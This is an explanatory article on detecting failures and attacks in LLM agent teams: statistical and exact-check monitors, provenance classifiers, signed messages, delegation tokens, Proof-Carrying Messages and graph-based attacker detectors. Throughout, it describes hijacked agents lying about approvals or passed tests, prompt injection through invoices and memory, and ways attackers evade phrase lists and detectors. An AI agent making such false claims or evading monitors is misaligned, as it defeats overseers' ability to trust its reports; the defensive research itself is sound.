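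Dubey's language-model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, missed different failures from the monitor. It detected 54.8% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. It caught all 21 cases in which the agent's goal changed but only 18% of those with corrupted context. The monitor caught every case of corrupted context in the same collection, presumably because the corruption disturbed the agent's behaviour as well as its data. Using both would catch more failures than using either alone, but would also raise more false alarms.

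### Exact checks and a second attempt

Ordinary software can find some mistakes by recalculating. If an agent reads invoices for 120, 80 and 45 euros and reports a total of 254, the software can add up the tool results and find that the total should be 245.

Dubey's first check, on totals, does this. The second checks that the agent made every call the task requires, such as opening all three invoices. On one set of runs, the first check alone caught 60% of failures, and the two together caught 96%. Neither raised a false alarm on the 63 healthy runs. On the same set, the CUSUM monitor caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms on 11 of the 63 healthy runs (17%).

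Dubey wrote these checks after looking at failures in that set, so a later set of 120 runs with new tasks is a fairer test. On that later set, the check on totals caught 54% of failures, and both checks together caught 93%, again with no false alarms on 64 healthy runs. With so few healthy runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 5%. The same checks, unchanged, caught all 110 failures on Llama, with no false alarms on ten healthy runs. Unlike the statistical monitor, they don't depend on how a particular model normally writes.

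These two checks depend on the task. Dubey's tasks end in a total and have a known list of required calls, but a request to draft a diplomatic reply has neither. If an attacker changes the 80-euro invoice to 800 euros, a reported total of 965 also passes, because it is the correct sum of the altered data. A third check, which tests whether a tool's result has a form that the tool can return, would also accept the forged invoice. This check raised no false alarms on 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of cases with corrupted context.

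Dubey then used the alarms to repair runs. Software returned each of 55 failed runs to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, and the agent continued from there. What it received at that point made a large difference:

| Message to the agent | Runs recovered |
|---|---|
| No message, just another attempt | 16% |
| An instruction to check its work | 36% |
| The name of the failed check | 45% |
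| The failed check's finding, with values | 36% |
| Advice to use its calculator | 28% |

Another attempt can succeed by luck, so the other results should be compared with the 16%. Only the 45% result remained statistically significant after Dubey corrected for testing several messages. The message with values contained the correct total in 26 of the 55 cases, yet it recovered no more runs than a plain instruction to check the work, so the extra recoveries did not come from giving the agent the answer.

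Naming the failed check raised overall task success from 52% to 73% and took about one extra model call per run. It broke no correct runs, because the checks had flagged none of them. Retrying didn't help when a tool was broken, because the tool returned the same bad result, so the useful response was to stop early. In a separate test of looping agents, the system ended the run after 10 steps instead of 30.

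### Learning the limits of ordinary work

An operator can also learn from earlier runs which tool calls are ordinary, instead of writing a check for each task. Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, combine this approach with provenance. For every argument in a tool call, their system records whether the value came from the user's request, a trusted tool such as the contact list, or an untrusted one such as the inbox. A proposed action then goes through up to three checks:

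1. A classifier compares the order of the calls and the origin of their arguments with earlier runs. It allows the action, blocks it or marks it as ambiguous.
2. For ambiguous actions, software consults an allowlist of values from earlier legitimate runs. A known account number passes if it also comes from a trusted source this time.
3. A language model judges whatever remains by comparing the action with the user's request.

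In one of the test workspaces, users sometimes ask the agent to email an address that an attack also tries to make it email. A simple list of permitted recipients has to allow both emails or block both. Agent-Sentry sends the attack's email to the judge because the address came from an untrusted tool result. The judge blocks it because the user had asked only to delete a calendar event.

Sequeira and colleagues report that Agent-Sentry blocks 94.3% of successful injections and allows 95.1% of benign executions on AgentDojo and a related benchmark, AgentDyn. These figures come from a version fitted to the same runs that they used to test it. They chose this setting because the competing systems' policies also drew on full knowledge of the benchmark. Performance was lower on runs that the system had not seen:

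| Runs used for fitting | Classifier | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test runs themselves | Rules | 94.3% | 95.1% |
| Other runs from the same benchmarks | Rules | 93.2% | 87.1% |
| Mostly other runs from the same benchmarks | Decision trees | 91.2% | 69.1% |
| A different benchmark | Rules | 95.0% | 79.1% |
| A different benchmark | Decision trees | 90.9% | 64.4% |

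The share of attacks blocked hardly changes, but the share of harmless runs allowed drops sharply. An operator with plenty of records might get better results than those in the table. On the researchers' own benchmark of 5,380 runs, the decision-tree version blocked 96.8% of attacks and allowed 96.4% of harmless runs, measured on runs not used for training, and the judge decided only 3.1% of actions. But the operator's records must include both attacks and legitimate work, because the classifier learns from labelled examples of each.

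The provenance records are a weak point because the agent's own language model fills in the source of each value, and an injection might influence what it writes. Agent-Sentry compares the recorded sources with the tool results, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Sequeira and colleagues also warn that the judge may accept a forged invoice that looks identical to a real one.

### Learning a map of the agent's steps

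An automaton is a map of the states a system can be in and the moves between them. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) builds one by giving each type of action its own state and drawing an arrow wherever one action directly followed another. If a coding agent searches, edits, searches again and then runs its program, both searches belong to the same state, with a loop between searching and editing. Maps of twelve datasets had 7 to 43 states, and each took a fraction of a second to build.

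A run that makes a move missing from the map is unusual. When Cho and colleagues shuffled the steps of real runs, the map rejected at least 99.9% of them. But failed runs generally follow the same arrows as successful ones, so whether a run fit the map predicted success no better than chance. Prediction improved when the researchers added details about each state, such as how often errors occurred there, and a measure of how improbable the moves were. With this information about complete runs, the AUROC reached 0.94 on the best dataset.

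Predicting failure during a run is harder. Cho and colleagues built a monitor for SWE-agent, a coding agent that failed in 84.3% of the recorded runs. The monitor raised its alarms about a third of the way through, and its F1 of 0.904 was slightly below the 0.914 that flagging every run would score. Its published precision and detection rate imply false alarms on roughly 84% of successful runs. In addition, 97% of SWE-agent's failures appeared suddenly, without gradual warning signs, so a running sum would probably have little to accumulate for them.

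The maps transferred between models much better than Dubey's monitor did. On simulated customer-service tasks, one map built from the runs of four models fitted each model's runs perfectly. Moving a failure predictor from one model to another lowered its average AUROC from 0.877 to 0.786. The available tools and the task largely determine which action can follow which, but Dubey's monitor also relies on details of the text, which vary more between models.

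Cho and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.817 for their method across five datasets, against 0.641 for ProbGuard. However, nobody had written yes/no questions about danger for these tasks, so ProbGuard had to use the action types as its states. The result mainly shows how much ProbGuard depends on an expert's choice of states.

Using only the latest action as the state also discards history. A search for an invoice and a search for passwords may be the same state on the map. *ATLAS* (2026) instead uses a language model to sort actions and their results into categories, then infers hidden states from whole runs. Two searches can then belong to different states if different behaviour tends to follow them.

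### When legitimate work is new

A monitor fitted to past runs can raise false alarms on new kinds of tasks, just as the payee rule did on first payments to new payees. When a company's assistant first pays a foreign supplier, for example, the sequence of steps may be new as well as the payee, because the assistant has to read a contract and convert a currency.

Sequeira and colleagues expect Agent-Sentry to send unfamiliar cases to the judge, but it blocked between 21% and 36% of harmless runs when they fitted it to one benchmark and tested it on another. The new runs contained unfamiliar sequences of tools, and users more often told the agent to take important details from a file instead of stating them in the request.

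They recommend regularly updating the reference data with newly observed runs. This would help with the foreign supplier, but an unnoticed attack could also be recorded as ordinary work. The reference data can also contain failures that no attacker caused. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, the models' performance began to decline at the first turn, so even the earliest part of a dialogue was not a clean example of normal behaviour.

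The agent may also change while the work stays the same. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* notes that drift can come from a new model, search system, tool or refusal policy. After such an update, a burst of alarms might only mean that the monitor needs recalibration. An operator would need a record of updates to tell whether the alarms came from an update or an attack.

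One way to tolerate variation is to look for what successful runs have in common. *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (2026) presents a method that uses two to ten recorded runs to identify the states that every successful run must visit. A loading screen that appears in only some runs counts as optional. For payments, such a method might learn that the assistant must match the invoice to an order but may read its emails in any sequence. The foreign payment would then pass if the assistant had matched the invoice.

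With so few examples, though, an optional step can look essential. If a step occurs in 70% of successful runs, there is a 17% chance that five recorded runs will all include it. The monitor would then raise a false alarm on every new run that leaves it out.

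## How can an agent verify who sent a message and whether it is true?

Past runs show what an agent's messages usually look like, but a false message can look exactly like a true one. To tell them apart, the receiver needs evidence from outside the text. Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, gives an example in which agent A asks agent B to refund $120 on order 81. A adds that a person named Alice approved refunds of up to $200 for this order and that the refund tests passed. Before paying, B needs to establish four things:

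- whether A sent the message
- whether anyone altered it on the way
- whether A has permission to ask for this refund
- whether the events that A reports happened

Verifying that a message came from agent A and arrived unaltered doesn't show that what it says is true. If planted text has hijacked A, the message may report an approval that Alice never gave.

### Signatures and signed agent descriptions

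A digital signature can show who sent a message and whether anyone altered it. The sender keeps a private key secret and can give the matching public key to anyone. Software combines the message with the private key to produce the signature, and the recipient uses the public key to check that the signature fits the message. If someone changes $120 to $1,200 on the way, the check fails. This works only if the recipient has the right public key and only the sender has the private key.

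A copy of a signed message is still valid, so an attacker who records the refund request could send it again to trigger a second refund. To prevent replays, the sender includes the time and a number it uses only once, and the receiver stores the numbers it has seen. Ghosh modelled such a receiver using a standard method for signing web requests, and it caught 30 of 50 replays. Ten of the 20 it missed arrived after a restart had erased the stored numbers. One remedy is for a restarted receiver to refuse every message signed before it began its new record.

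Agents from different organisations can communicate through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol introduced by Google and now at version 1.0. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, which the Agentic AI Foundation describes as a file stating who the agent is, what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in. Version 1.0 lets the owner sign this card. To check the signature, the client first puts the card's fields and spacing into a standard form, because a difference in spacing alone would otherwise make the check fail. It then fetches the public key identified in the signature and uses it to verify the signature, as another article from the foundation explains.

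If an agent's card is unsigned, someone who tampers with it could send the client's calls to another server, remove a login requirement or advertise abilities the agent lacks. *Card Signing*, a documentation page for the agent-building framework AG2, gives these reasons for signing, but AG2 makes both signing and checking optional. According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, the specification says only that owners may sign cards and that clients should verify any signatures they find. If a client also accepts unsigned cards, an attacker could therefore remove the signature and alter the card. The client also needs a list of signers it trusts, because anyone can create a key and sign a card with it.

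The signature on a card doesn't cover the messages that A sends later. In Ghosh's tests, a receiver that checked only signed cards accepted all 712 false messages. An operator can add signatures to the messages too, but a hijacked A would sign its false claims with its genuine key. Ghosh also cites *A2ABreak*, a 2026 analysis that found 11 vulnerabilities in the A2A specification. One is that an agent's identity can get lost when a task passes through several agents.

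### Labels and names in the text

Some defences rely on the language model to keep track of who is speaking. In 2024, Lee and Tiwari, who studied self-copying prompts, proposed putting a label before each agent's output to show that it came from another agent and not from the user, and recommended combining this with other safeguards. The model reads the label as text and can ignore it. The label may stop agent B from treating agent A's words as the user's, but it gives B no evidence that Alice approved the refund.

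*AgentSafe* (Mao, Meng and colleagues, 2025) combines permission levels with an identity check. Each agent has a level, and a message goes through only if the sender's level is at least as high as the receiver's. This stops a low-level agent that reads web pages from giving orders to a high-level agent that makes payments. Applied strictly, the rule also blocks legitimate requests, including A's refund request if B has the higher level. For the identity check, a language model extracts every identity mentioned in the message, and the system compares each one with the sender's.

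Mao and colleagues tested this with six ordinary agents and one attacker. After five turns of conversation, the system withstood 77.5% of identity-manipulation attacks on one of their two datasets, but after 50 turns it withstood only 45.8%. Without the system, the agents withstood 30.9% and 23.1% respectively. The check helped throughout, but a defence that fails more than half the time in a long conversation can't protect payments. Verifying a signature would work equally well at turn 5 and turn 50, because no model has to interpret the text.

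### Tokens that state what the sender may do

Online services usually handle permission through OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise an application to act for them. The application receives a token, a signed digital pass, and presents it with each request. Anyone who holds the common kind of token can use it.

Goswami (2025), in *Agentic JWT*, argues that this is too coarse for agents. Several agents in one program may share a token, and the service that receives it can't tell which of them is acting or whether the request follows from what the user wanted. For example, an agent that only classifies files might trick a more privileged agent into changing critical ones. Goswami's design therefore ties each request to one agent and one step of an approved workflow:

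1. The operator registers each agent and workflow with an authorisation server. The agent's identity is a checksum, a short code that software calculates from its prompt template, tools and settings.
2. When an agent wants to call an outside service, a library in its program recalculates the checksum and requests a token for the current step.
3. The server compares the checksum with the registered one. It also checks that the workflow allows this step, and it checks the chain of agents that passed the task on.
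4. If everything matches, the server issues an *intent token* that names the workflow, the step, the agent and the chain.
5. The agent signs its request with its own private key, so a thief who copies the token can't use it. The service checks both the token and the signature before acting.

With such a token, B could confirm that A is at the "issue refund" step of a registered returns workflow. A request to change the customer's address would need a different step. But a hijacked A could raise the refund amount while at the right step, so the operator would also have to put the order number and a maximum amount in the token. The token format allows such details, since Goswami's sample token specifies a code repository and version.

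An agent hijacked by a malicious email can have the same checksum as a healthy one, because the email doesn't change the agent's template, tools or settings. Goswami acknowledges that when a program inserts outside text into the template, it is difficult to distinguish a legitimate insertion from an injected instruction. How the design handles this still needs testing in real situations. Operators also have to re-register an agent whenever its prompt or tools change.

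The evidence for the design is thin so far. Goswami built a prototype in which four agents find and patch vulnerable software, and reports that it blocked every threat in the threat model, but leaves the full results to a later paper. Goswami's proposal, *Secure Intent Protocol* (2025), is an individual draft with no standing as an internet standard, and its June 2026 revision expires on 29 December 2026.

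In Goswami's design, a server signs the token. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes that the user also sign a token. This token refers to the user's and the agent's identity tokens and can include an expiry time, so a service can verify that a particular person gave this agent certain powers.

### How limits get lost when agents pass a task on

Suppose Alice approves a refund of up to $200 on order 81, valid for one hour. A coordinating agent summarises this as "Alice approved a refund on order 81", and the next agent shortens it to "refunds approved". By the time the message reaches B, it has lost the amount, the order and the deadline, although each summary seemed reasonable. Yang and colleagues warn that even when every exchange is valid on its own, summarising, translating or delegating can remove the origin, purpose or authority that a later decision depends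 on.

A record of who passed the task to whom doesn't restore those limits. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that an existing OAuth extension can list everyone in such a chain but doesn't work out a smaller set of permissions at each handoff. *HDP* (2026) describes a signed record that links an agent's task to the person who authorised it, but it also leaves enforcement to other systems. An auditor could use these records to find where a limit disappeared, but B may already have made the payment by then.

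To keep the limits in force, software has to check that each handoff narrows the permission or leaves it the same. *AGENTCAP* (2026) expresses this as five conditions on a new permission, marked with a dash, and the one it comes from:

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

When an agent passes on a permission, the action a and the resource r must stay the same. The number of calls b cannot increase, the expiry time e cannot be later, and the number of further handoffs d must fall. For example, if the coordinator may issue up to three refunds on order 81 before 18:00 and allow two further handoffs, it can give A permission for one refund before 17:00 with one further handoff. It can't give A four refunds or a refund on order 82. These conditions compare each new permission only with its source, so they would let the coordinator give three refunds each to two agents. The two agents' calls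 must therefore also be counted together.

*AIP* (2026) applies the same principle using a token to which each agent adds a signed block. The block states who the agent is delegating to, for what purpose and within what limits, and the token fails verification if any block widens a permission. Such schemes don't yet work together. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that a project at NIST, the US standards agency, considers the lack of a standard format for delegation chains a serious obstacle to adoption by companies.

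### Checking messages against declared flows

Another way to preserve limits is to stop agents from exchanging free text. In *Maris* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2025), each agent has a list of the tools it may use and the kinds of message it may send, and each kind of message has fixed fields. Software drafts these lists from the agents' instructions and tool descriptions. Before a message is sent, a monitor checks that the sender is allowed to send it and that each field has the right type. MonPoly, the program that Kekatos and colleagues used to check tool calls, then checks the message against policies written in temporal logic.

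Cui and colleagues describe one policy that hides patients' phone numbers from a supervisor agent and another that allows messages to patients only if an agent has queried the patient database within the past hour. A similar policy could allow A's refund request only after an approval for the same order. The fixed fields would keep the amount and order number from being lost in a summary.

Cui and colleagues tested Maris on healthcare, supply-chain and travel tasks. Attack success fell to 0%, Maris added an average delay of 4.87%, and they report that the agents still completed their tasks. Like Agent-C's 100% compliance, the 0% largely follows from the design, and it is weak evidence about harms that the policies don't cover. Maris also can't check whether a field's contents are true, since "Approved by Alice" has the right type even if Alice has never seen the request.

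### How a message can carry evidence

To find out whether Alice approved the refund, B needs a record that A could not have written. Ghosh's protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), published in October 2026, provides one in five steps:

1. Before each tool call, A has to ask a separate service called the signer. The signer can allow the call, refuse it or ask a person. It holds all the keys, so A can't sign anything itself.
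2. For calls that matter, a separate program called an executor runs the tool and reports the result to the signer. If A runs a tool itself, the signer marks the result as A's own report.
3. The signer adds each decision, approval and result to a log that A can't write to.
4. When A writes to B, it attaches the log records that support each claim. The signer adds the time and a single-use number, then signs the whole message. It refuses if the message names anyone but A as the sender.
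5. B's software checks the message using public keys it already has, without contacting A or the signer.

The log is a *Merkle tree*, a structure that lets B check one record without seeing the rest. Software calculates a short code, or hash, for each record. It then combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats this with the results until one hash remains. The signer signs this final hash. To show that a record is in the log, A sends B the record and the other hashes B needs to recalculate the final one. For a log with a million records, B needs about 20 hashes. If A changes a single character of the record, B's result won't match the signed hash.

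B's software then gives each claim one of three results. A claim is *proven* if a valid record from someone other than A supports it. It is *unproven* if there is no evidence or only A's word, and *failed* if the evidence is invalid or contradicts it. B's software rejects any message with a failed claim. If no claim has failed but at least one is unproven, it labels the message "accept-unproven", and B should treat the unproven claims as A's word.

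To prove that Alice approved an action, A has to attach three linked records of the action it proposed, the signer's question to Alice and her answer. Her answer alone is not enough because A chooses the names of its own calls. A could give the name "refund-81-approved" to a harmless call that reads a file, get Alice to approve that call and then cite her approval as permission for the refund. The linked records show what she approved, and a further check compares that with what A is now requesting.

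Alice's approval also allows the signer to issue a *grant*, a signed permission for refunds of up to $200 on order 81 within one hour. If A may pass the grant on, the new grant can only be narrower. In Ghosh's demonstration, B's software accepts the $120 request and rejects one for $500. If A also claims, without evidence, that the refund tests passed, the software marks that claim unproven. To prove it, A would need a record showing that an executor ran that exact test command and that the tests passed.

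### What the tests found

Ghosh created 926 messages from runs with real software tests, web requests, file changes and human approvals. Of these, 712 were lies, such as invented events, altered records, replays and widened grants. Ghosh checked them with PCM and with models of existing protocols:

| What the receiver checks | Lies accepted (of 712) |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond plain A2A | 712 |
| Signed Agent Card | 712 |
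| Signed web requests, with replay checks | 682 |
| Receipts showing that the cited records are in a trusted log | 550 |
| Signed payment mandates (AP2) | 504 |
| Web signatures, log receipts and payment mandates together | 365 |
| Proof-Carrying Messages | 10 |

Log receipts failed mainly because they don't connect a claim to the right record, so A can cite a genuine record of one event as evidence for another. Payment mandates show who authorised a purchase, but they weren't designed to prove that tests passed or that a file changed. The table therefore shows which lies each protocol allows, not how well each does its own job. Ghosh built these models from the protocols' specifications and did not run their software.

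PCM rejected 626 of the lies and marked another 76 as unproven. Those 76 are harmless only if B acts on the label. If B pays whenever PCM doesn't reject a message, the number of accepted lies rises from 10 to 86, or 12% of the total.

Before the tests, Ghosh set targets of accepting no lies and proving at least 99% of honest claims, and PCM missed both. It proved 76 of 78 honest claims (97.4%). The two failures came from web requests that received a "not found" reply, which the executor recorded as errors even though A had reached the server as it claimed. PCM met two other targets. It left unproven all 72 claims that rested only on the agent's own report, and two separately written checking programs agreed on every message.

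Ghosh designed the protocol, the lies and the models of its rivals, so someone else needs to repeat the comparison. The first version of PCM accepted 23 of 687 lies, including some in which a person had approved a smaller refund than the agent requested. Ghosh fixed these faults and retested PCM on an enlarged version of the same collection. The final count of 10 accepted lies is therefore partly due to fixing known weaknesses, and new kinds of lies might succeed more often.

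The checks add little overhead. A message with one claim is typically 4 to 6 kilobytes, about 7 to 13 times the size of the same message without proof, and checking it takes about a millisecond. The sender waits about a second for the log to include its latest records. Setting up the system is more demanding, because an operator has to route every tool call through the signer and the important ones through an executor. The rules for sending these messages over A2A are still drafts.

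### What the evidence depends on

With PCM, B has to trust the signer instead of A. Someone who stole the signer's key could send messages as any agent, issue any grant and invent records of approvals. Outside witnesses can countersign the log to make rewritten history easier to detect, but they don't countersign messages or grants. The signer therefore has to run where A can't reach it, for example on a separate machine. B also has to trust the executors. If an executor recorded a web request under the name of a tool that runs commands, a successful request could count as a passed test. Nobody can cancel a grant early, so the signer limits the original grants to 24 hours.

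All ten accepted lies used records that were genuine but out of date. In five, the tests passed, the code changed and the tests then failed, but the sender cited the earlier pass. In the other five, the sender cited the first version of a file that it had since overwritten. B can refuse old evidence, or require evidence newer than the last change it knows about. Ghosh has designed a later version in which the sender must include every record of its run since the cited event, which adds about one kilobyte per record. That would reveal a later failure in the same run, but not a change that someone else made outside it. In the current version, A chooses which records to send, so B can't use them to confirm that something did not happen.

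A log of an agent's actions can't verify some claims. It can show that a test command succeeded, but not that the tests checked anything important, and some test programs report success even when they run no tests. It can show that A fetched a page from a particular server and that Alice approved a refund, but not that the page was accurate or that Alice read the request carefully. If the customer is owed $120 and a hijacked A requests the full $200, B's software accepts the message because all the signatures and records are valid and the amount is within the limit.

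## How can harmful messages and their spread be detected?

Logs and signatures can prove that a test ran or that a person approved a refund, but agents also send one another opinions, summaries and advice that no log can confirm. A monitor has to judge these messages by their content or by their effect on the team. It can check each message separately, or compare all the agents' messages and look for one that is inconsistent with the rest.

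### Checks on one message

Huang and colleagues proposed two such checks in 2024, called Inspector and Challenger. Inspector is an extra agent that reads each new message along with the conversation so far. If it judges that the message contains deliberate errors, it rewrites the message. Challenger instead changes the existing agents' instructions so that each agent labels every incoming message "safe" or "unsafe" before starting its own task.

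*GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) tested Challenger and Inspector on teams of four agents that debated a question while one of them argued for a wrong answer. With GPT-4o, the teams answered 70.2% of general-knowledge questions correctly without a defence, 45.2% with Challenger and 38.6% with Inspector. On competition mathematics, they scored 45.2% without a defence, 49.3% with Challenger and 44.7% with Inspector. Some of the damage may come from the wording of the instructions, because Challenger tells every agent that a malicious colleague is taking part, which could make it distrust good messages. Inspector also doubled the number of model calls. However, Zhou and colleagues were promoting a competing method and may not have tuned these two.

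Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *ChannelGuard*, use a comparison of texts instead of a judging model. In their system, a planner divides a task among three workers and a final model writes the answer. Software "gates" check text at six points, including the user's request, tool results, stored memory and the workers' messages. Each gate turns every sentence into a vector and compares it with 20 stored attack phrases:

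risk = highest similarity between any sentence and any stored phrase

If the risk is 0.60 or more, the gate blocks the text. Between 0.42 and 0.60, it forwards only the first two sentences, and below 0.42 it forwards the whole text. Because the gate scores sentences separately, an attacker can't hide an instruction by surrounding it with harmless text. A check takes about 5 milliseconds.

### What the gates stopped and what the models would have refused

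A low attack success rate doesn't show which part of a system stopped the attacks, so Hossain and colleagues recorded the first layer that stopped each one. The 90 attacks per model in the table arrived through tool results or stored memory. GPT-5 ran on Microsoft's Azure service, which has its own content filter.

| Model | Without gates | With gates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on Azure | Filter 54, model 36 | Gates 32, filter 22, model 36 |
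| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Model 90 | Gates 36, model 54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Model 90 | Gates 50, model 40 |
| Qwen3 4B | Model 84, 6 attacks succeeded | Gates 90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Model 90 | Gates 90 |

Without the gates, only six of the 450 attacks succeeded, all of them on Qwen. The gates stopped every attack on Llama, but none of those attacks had succeeded without the gates either. Blocking a text counts as a success for the gate even if the model would have ignored the instruction. Hossain and colleagues argue that the gates are still valuable because they stay in place when a developer changes the model or the cloud provider. That is a reasonable argument for a second layer, but these results are weak evidence that the gates prevent harm.

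The evidence is stronger for malicious instructions in the user's own request. The gates lowered the success rate of these attacks from 80% to 3% on Qwen and from 77% to 10% on Llama. When Hossain and colleagues removed only the gate on the user's request, the rates went back up to 73% on Qwen and 77% on Llama, so that gate was responsible for the reduction. On GPT-5, the rate fell from 33% to 17%, but with 30 questions per test, that difference could be due to chance.

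The gates between agents helped less. When one attack tried to push all the workers toward the same answer, the gate on the workers' messages blocked it in all 30 runs on Qwen but in only 11 on Llama. On Llama, the attack succeeded twice both with and without the gates. The gates on the planner's subtasks and on the combined answers rarely or never blocked anything at the normal setting.

The phrase list does little to stop attacks that are reworded but keep the same meaning. These attacks succeeded in 60% of runs on Qwen with the gates and 63% without them, and the rates on Llama and GPT-5 did not change. A Claude-based classifier that judged the user's request stopped all the reworded attacks on both open models, but 43% still succeeded on GPT-5. The gates raised no false alarms in 30 harmless runs on each open model, but with so few runs the true false-alarm rate could be nearly 10%.

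A phrase list also can't catch a false statement that contains no instruction. "The supplier has moved to a new bank" could be ordinary news or the start of a theft. To judge it, a monitor needs something to compare it with, such as the other agents' messages.

### The team as a graph

A graph can represent a team of agents as points, called nodes, joined by links, called edges. Each node is an agent, and each edge is a channel along which one agent sends messages to another. In a chain, each agent passes its message to the next. In a star, one central agent exchanges messages with all the others, who don't contact each other. A tree branches out from one agent, and a random graph has no planned shape.

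Suppose five agents, A to E, all talk to one another about an invoice. A, B, C and D recommend paying the supplier's saved account. E claims that the supplier has changed banks and that the payment must go to a new account. Software turns each message into a vector. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two, with (1, 0) for each of the first four messages and (0.2, 1) for E's. The cosine similarity is 1 between any two of the first four messages and about 0.2 between E's message and any of the others.

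A monitor that compares these messages has to read all of them. Yang and colleagues point out that a broader view reveals more of an attack but also concentrates sensitive information in the monitor, so the operator has to trust the monitor with that information.

### Learning from labelled attackers

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, train a classifier on conversations in which they know which agents are attackers. After each round of discussion, a *graph neural network* combines each agent's vector with those of the agents that send it messages. A neural network of this kind can therefore use an agent's position in the team as well as its words. It then gives each agent a score f and converts it to a probability:

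p = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

If agents A to D each score −2 and E scores 2, the probability of being an attacker is 12% for each of A to D and 88% for E. With a cutoff of 50%, G-Safeguard removes the edges that lead out from E. In the next round, A to D no longer receive E's messages, but E still receives theirs.

Wang and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on conversations between GPT-4o-mini agents, then tested it on five models, the newest from 2024, in chains, trees, stars and random graphs. The standard test has eight agents, three of which the attacker controls. Attack success is the share of agents that act maliciously or answer incorrectly. In a star of DeepSeek-V3 agents answering common-sense questions, this share rose from 25% before the discussion to 74% after three rounds without G-Safeguard, and to 29% with it. The defence stopped most of the spread but did not correct the initial errors.

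G-Safeguard also worked in larger teams without new training. It reduced attack success after three rounds from 51% to 12% with 65 agents, and from 23% to 2% with 80. But with Claude 3.5 Haiku, attacks through tools succeeded more often with G-Safeguard than without it in all four team shapes. In a star, for example, the success rate was 25% with it and 17% without. This could happen if G-Safeguard wrongly cut off honest agents whose objections had been useful, but the published results don't show whether it did.

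### Detecting outliers without labels

Operators rarely have labelled examples of new attacks. In *BlindGuard*, Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters by training G-Safeguard on prompt injection and testing it on poisoned memory. Its AUROC for telling attackers from honest agents was between 0.60 and 0.64, compared with at least 0.94 when its training had included poisoned memory.

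Their own method, BlindGuard, needs only conversations without attacks. For each agent, it combines the vector of the agent's own message, the average of its neighbours' vectors and the average for the whole team. It creates artificial attackers by adding random changes to some of the normal vectors, and learns to place normal agents close together and altered ones further away. In use, it gives each agent this score:

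score = −(average similarity to all agents, including itself)

With the simplified vectors from the invoice example, A's average similarity is (4 × 1 + 0.2)/5 = 0.84, so its score is −0.84. E's average similarity is (1 + 4 × 0.2)/5 = 0.36, so its score is −0.36. This is the highest score, so BlindGuard cuts E off from the others.

With GPT-4o-mini agents, BlindGuard's AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.94 depending on the attack and how the team was connected. On common-sense questions, BlindGuard lowered attack success after three rounds from 50% to 22% in a star-shaped team and from 42% to 30% in a random graph. G-Safeguard, which was trained on labelled attacks of the same kind, lowered both to 19%. BlindGuard added about two seconds to a 32-second discussion.

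These results depend partly on the number of attackers, which an operator wouldn't know. Every team contained three attackers, and BlindGuard always disconnected the three agents with the highest scores. When it used a fixed threshold instead, attack success in a star network rose from 22% to 27% for prompt injection and from 9% to 16% for poisoned memory. In a chain, the threshold worked as well as knowing the exact number.

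The remaining damage also depends on how susceptible the other agents are to the attack. With the weaker model Qwen3 8B, BlindGuard ranked the agents about as accurately as before. But in a random graph, the attack success rate was still 46% after three rounds, compared with 75% without a defence.

Miao and colleagues tried two ways of evading BlindGuard, their detector. In the first, one attacker wrote something irrelevant to draw attention while the others stayed subtle. In the second, the attackers knew the correct answer and imitated the reasoning behind it while arguing for a wrong one. BlindGuard still had an AUROC of at least 0.76 against these imitators.

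### Rebuilding each round of the discussion

GUARDIAN also works without labels, but it uses the discussion's earlier rounds to judge the latest one. It builds one graph per round, with edges from each agent to the agents that read its message in the next round. A neural network compresses these graphs into fewer numbers and then rebuilds the latest messages and edges. It rebuilds common patterns well, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt version marks a message or edge as unusual. For messages, this *reconstruction error* is the squared distance between the original and rebuilt message vectors.

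In the invoice example, suppose the network rebuilds A's vector (1, 0) as (0.9, 0.1), an error of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and E's vector (0.2, 1) as (0.6, 0.4), an error of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. GUARDIAN adds a similar error for the edges, removes the agent with the highest total and continues with the remaining four. It then updates the network on the new round, without the removed agents.

Zhou and colleagues tested GUARDIAN mainly on debates between four agents. In one debate, the agents disagreed on the answer to a mathematics problem. GUARDIAN removed the attacker after the first round and a mistaken agent after the second, and the remaining two agreed on the correct answer. With one attacker in a team of GPT-4o agents, GUARDIAN raised accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 70.2% to 81.5%, and on mathematics from 45.2% to 72.1%.

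However, most of this gain may not come from detecting anomalies. DyLAN, a framework that selects the most useful agents and stops when they agree, reached 80.1% and 70.3% without a security check. GUARDIAN scored less than two percentage points higher on each test.

Zhou and colleagues report detection rates between 67% and 95% for GUARDIAN, but they calculate them differently from other monitors' detection rates. GUARDIAN removes one agent at a time, and its detection rate is the share of removals in which the agent was faulty, with more weight on early rounds. At a rate of 67%, about a third of the removals, by weight, were of agents that were not faulty. Using information from earlier rounds didn't always help either. On mathematics with GPT-3.5 Turbo and no attacker, GUARDIAN's accuracy fell from 56.2% with four agents to 45.5% with seven, while the accuracy of a version that used only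 the current round rose from 49.3% to 53.2%.

### Predicting a message's effect before delivery

All three graph methods evaluate agents using messages the agents have already produced. BlindGuard can cut an agent off before its message travels further, but none of the three can undo a tool call the agent has made. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead checks each message before its receiver reads it.

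An initial experiment compared six agents working on the same task with and without an attack. No single agent's state, measured as a vector, changed by more than 3%, but the state of the team as a whole changed by 52%. A monitor that checked only for one very unusual agent could have missed this attack.

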